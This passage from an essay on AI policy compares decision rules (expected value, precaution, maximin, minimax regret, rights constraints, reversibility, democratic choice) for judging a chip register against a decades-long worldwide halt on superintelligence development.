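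The mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for rushing ahead, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the forum LessWrong complained that the paper assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and that people would still quote it in favour of acceleration. The reply was that a view nobody should adopt on its own can still be one part of a sensible overall judgement. Bostrom says in the paper that his results don't by themselves support any particular policy.

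### Precaution and the worst case

Some people would reject all these calculations because nobody knows the probabilities. They may prefer a precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that one motive for such a principle is that people have often ignored early warnings and suffered avoidable damage.

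The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the precautionary principle in *The Paralyzing Principle*. He points out that there are risks on every side, so anyone who took precautions against all of them could neither act nor refrain from acting. For example, a worldwide halt to AI can be supported as a precaution against extinction and opposed as a precaution against permanent tyranny or nuclear war. The principle helps when one option is much safer than the other, but the two sides dispute whether that is true here.

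A stricter rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls this a terrible idea for regulation in general because it is likely to leave people worse off, just as a person who followed it would never cross a road. But he thinks it can make sense when the worst case is so likely or so bad that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify removing it anyway, when extreme harms are more likely than merely bad ones, or when regulators can't assign any probabilities at all. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, he suggests that AI may be a case of the last kind.

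Even then, maximin doesn't favour a halt. The worst outcome is extinction either way, because a secret project might succeed even under a halt. The two options tie unless a halt reduces the danger to zero, and nobody claims that it would. Someone could prefer the option that makes extinction less likely, but that requires a judgement about probabilities, which maximin was supposed to avoid.

A related rule, minimax regret, does separate them. It compares each choice with the best one a government could have made if it had known the truth, and favors the choice whose largest possible shortfall, or regret, is smallest. If AI kills everyone and a halt would have prevented it, the regret from not halting is close to 1 on the extinction scale. If AI would have been safe and the halt leads to tyranny, the regret from halting is about 0.5 in the earlier example. The rule therefore favors the halt.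 But it would do so even if the chance of extinction were one in a billion, because it ignores likelihood. Gan applies minimax regret to the narrower problem of how a regulator should divide a company's computing power before anyone knows how well safety research works. The rule suits that problem better because he compares a limited set of plausible cases.

### Is a 10% risk ever acceptable?

Scher and colleagues contrast AI with the nuclear industry and call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, which sets a limit on the risk rather than weighing it against costs. Taken as an absolute rule, this would mean that no cost of controls could justify continuing AI development at a 10% risk. In practice they are less absolute, because they also ask world leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of halts of different lengths.

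An absolute limit on risk can't guide a choice between options that all exceed it. A country that rejects a nuclear power station can usually get its electricity some other way. But if halting AI development cut a 10% risk to 7%, the remaining risk would still be intolerable by nuclear standards, so the limit would rule out both halting and continuing.

The absolute limit often isn't needed. In the first example, where the danger is 10%, the control has an expected benefit of 3% and an expected cost of 1.5%, so it is worth adopting even without the limit. The limit changes the answer only if the costs are much higher. If the control raised the chance of tyranny or war by 10 percentage points, it would do more expected harm than good, but the limit would still require it.

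The nuclear comparison is more useful as a point about the burden of proof. A reactor's operator has to show that the reactor is safe before switching it on. An AI company couldn't meet that standard for superintelligence today.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Expected-value calculations can lead to absurd conclusions if the possible loss is large enough. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites a low estimate of 10^16 future people, even if humanity never left Earth. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then save 10 million lives on average, and a government could use that to justify almost any cruelty. Some estimates that include people simulated on computers are as high as 10^58.

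Critics can use the same reasoning. If a permanent tyranny would ruin most of those lives, even a one-in-a-billion chance that a chip register leads to one would be a reason to scrap the register. The conclusion then depends on which unlikely disaster someone happens to consider.

One solution is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, though any cutoff is arbitrary. Jones avoids the problem in his main results by counting only people who are alive, and still finds that a 1% danger justifies a lot of spending. Critics are right to distrust arguments from astronomical numbers, but supporters of a halt who put the danger at 10% don't need such arguments.

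### Rights as limits on what governments may do

In an expected value calculation, a right is one more thing to weigh. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights are instead constraints on what anyone may do to a person, even for the sake of a better overall result. A government that accepted this view could not kill the night staff of a foreign data centre to make everyone else safer.

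Nozick left open whether such constraints hold even when breaking them would avert a moral catastrophe. Many philosophers who believe in constraints think they may be broken when the stakes are high enough. On this view, it would be wrong to torture one person to save two, but perhaps not to save a city. Human extinction would surely pass any reasonable threshold.

It is much harder to say whether a mere chance of extinction justifies overriding rights. If the decision rests on expected deaths, a 1% chance is equivalent to 80 million deaths, and any plausible case for a small risk to everybody would be enough to override rights. Requiring near-certainty, however, might force governments to wait until they could no longer prevent the disaster. Philosophers do not agree on how likely a disaster must be before it overrides rights, so anyone who argues that extreme stakes do so still has to specify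 the probability required.

Constraints can also count in favour of control. If people have a right not to have strangers put their lives at risk, a company that trains a dangerous system may be violating that right, and a government that stops the company is protecting it. Under this method, a control is easier to justify when the people it restricts or harms are endangering others. Limiting large training runs stops people from endangering others, while an attack that kills bystanders harms people who have endangered nobody. A ban on publishing research falls between the two, because publishing a paper only makes it easier for somebody else to do harm.

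### Preferring steps that governments can undo

When people can expect to learn more, they have a good reason to put off a choice they can't take back. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that delaying a transformative technology can be best if the damage it might do is irreversible. This favours a halt because a halt, unlike extinction, is reversible.

However, some effects of a halt may also be permanent. Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could become a lasting ban, or that the system built to enforce it could push the world towards totalitarianism. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, lifting it could cause a sudden and more dangerous jump in AI capabilities. Deaths among people waiting for better medicine would also be irreversible.

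Waiting is also useful only if governments learn something and act on it. In one of Bostrom's models, the chance of catastrophe is unknown at first and could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. Developers test the system each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the current risk. The best policy is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. But such tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Both are above the break-even point in the first example, so a system could do well in the tests and still be too dangerous to launch.

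Reversibility is more helpful for choosing between controls. It is a reason to prefer a licence that a regulator can grant later to a permanent ban, and a short register of chips to a permanent archive of what people used them for.

### Who should decide

All these methods require someone to judge how bad tyranny is compared with extinction, or how much future people matter. Cremer and Kemp argue that a small and unusual group has had too much influence over such judgements. They say an outlook they call the "techno-utopian approach" has dominated research on existential risk. It combines a wish to move beyond ordinary human biology, the aim of creating as much total happiness as possible, and a belief that the distant future matters most.

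Cremer and Kemp give some evidence that these views are rare. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes this aim of maximising happiness. Most existential risk researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of their funding comes from very rich donors. Cremer and Kemp admit that a view can be unrepresentative without being false. They worry about "response risk", the danger that a narrow group will recommend a response that does more harm than the original threat. They want researchers to state their moral assumptions openly and the public to help judge which risks are worth taking.

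This is a fair challenge to anyone who would impose a worldwide halt based on expert opinion. But the outlook they criticise doesn't generally favour permanent bans. They point out that under Bostrom's original definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. A permanent ban on superintelligence could bring about that outcome. The people building advanced AI are also a small, wealthy and unrepresentative group, and nobody elected them to take risks on everyone's behalf.

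A citizens' assembly could sensibly decide how much privacy people would give up for a given amount of safety. It would be less able to judge whether a chip register would work, so experts would still have to estimate *p*, *r* and much of *q*. National votes can't settle whether to impose a worldwide halt. Even if China's rulers let people choose, and both Chinese and American voters approved a halt, most of the people it would bind live elsewhere.

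### A chip register and a decades-long halt

Controls on AI could range from a national register of large chip clusters to a worldwide halt like the one in MIRI's draft treaty. The register would record only who owns the chips and where they are, and would expire after five years unless the legislature renewed it. The halt would last for several decades and ban some research.

| Method | Register with an expiry date | Worldwide halt for decades |
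|---|---|---|
| Expected value, living people only | Likely to pass | Passes only if the danger is very high |
| Expected value, future people included | Likely to pass | Passes if it lowers the total risk of extinction and lasting tyranny |
| Precaution | Mostly in favour | Points both ways |
| Maximin | A tie with doing nothing | A tie with doing nothing |
| The 10% limit | Far too weak alone | In favour, though the remaining danger may still exceed the limit |
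| Rights as constraints | Little to object to | Training limits may pass; the research ban is doubtful; attacks that kill bystanders fail unless the stakes override rights |
| Reversibility | Good, if officials delete the records | Better than extinction, but hard to undo fully |
| Democratic choice | A national legislature can decide | Most of the people affected may have no vote |

The register removes little danger directly, so most of its value comes from making a later halt more effective. Suppose there is a 10% chance that new evidence will raise *p* to 30% within five years. If a halt would then remove 0.3 of the danger with a register already in place but only 0.1 without one, the register is worth 0.1 × (0.3 − 0.1) × 30%, or 0.6% on the extinction scale. That is more than the certain harm assumed earlier for a whole sweeping control. With *L* at 0.5, the register's harms would cancel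 that value only if it raised the chance of lasting tyranny or great war by at least 1.2 percentage points.

For the halt, *c* could be much larger than the 0.5% in the first example. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, which adds up to 1.9 billion in thirty years, or nearly a quarter of the people now alive. If superintelligence had an even chance of preventing those deaths, a thirty-year halt would have a *c* of about 11%, and the break-even *p* would rise to about 40%. That *p* would fall to about 20% if researchers used the time well enough to double *r* to 0.6. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would end most deaths can use a much smaller *c*, and someone who counts future generations can almost ignore *c*.

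The register does well only as long as it stays small and the legislature checks whether it is still useful before renewing it.
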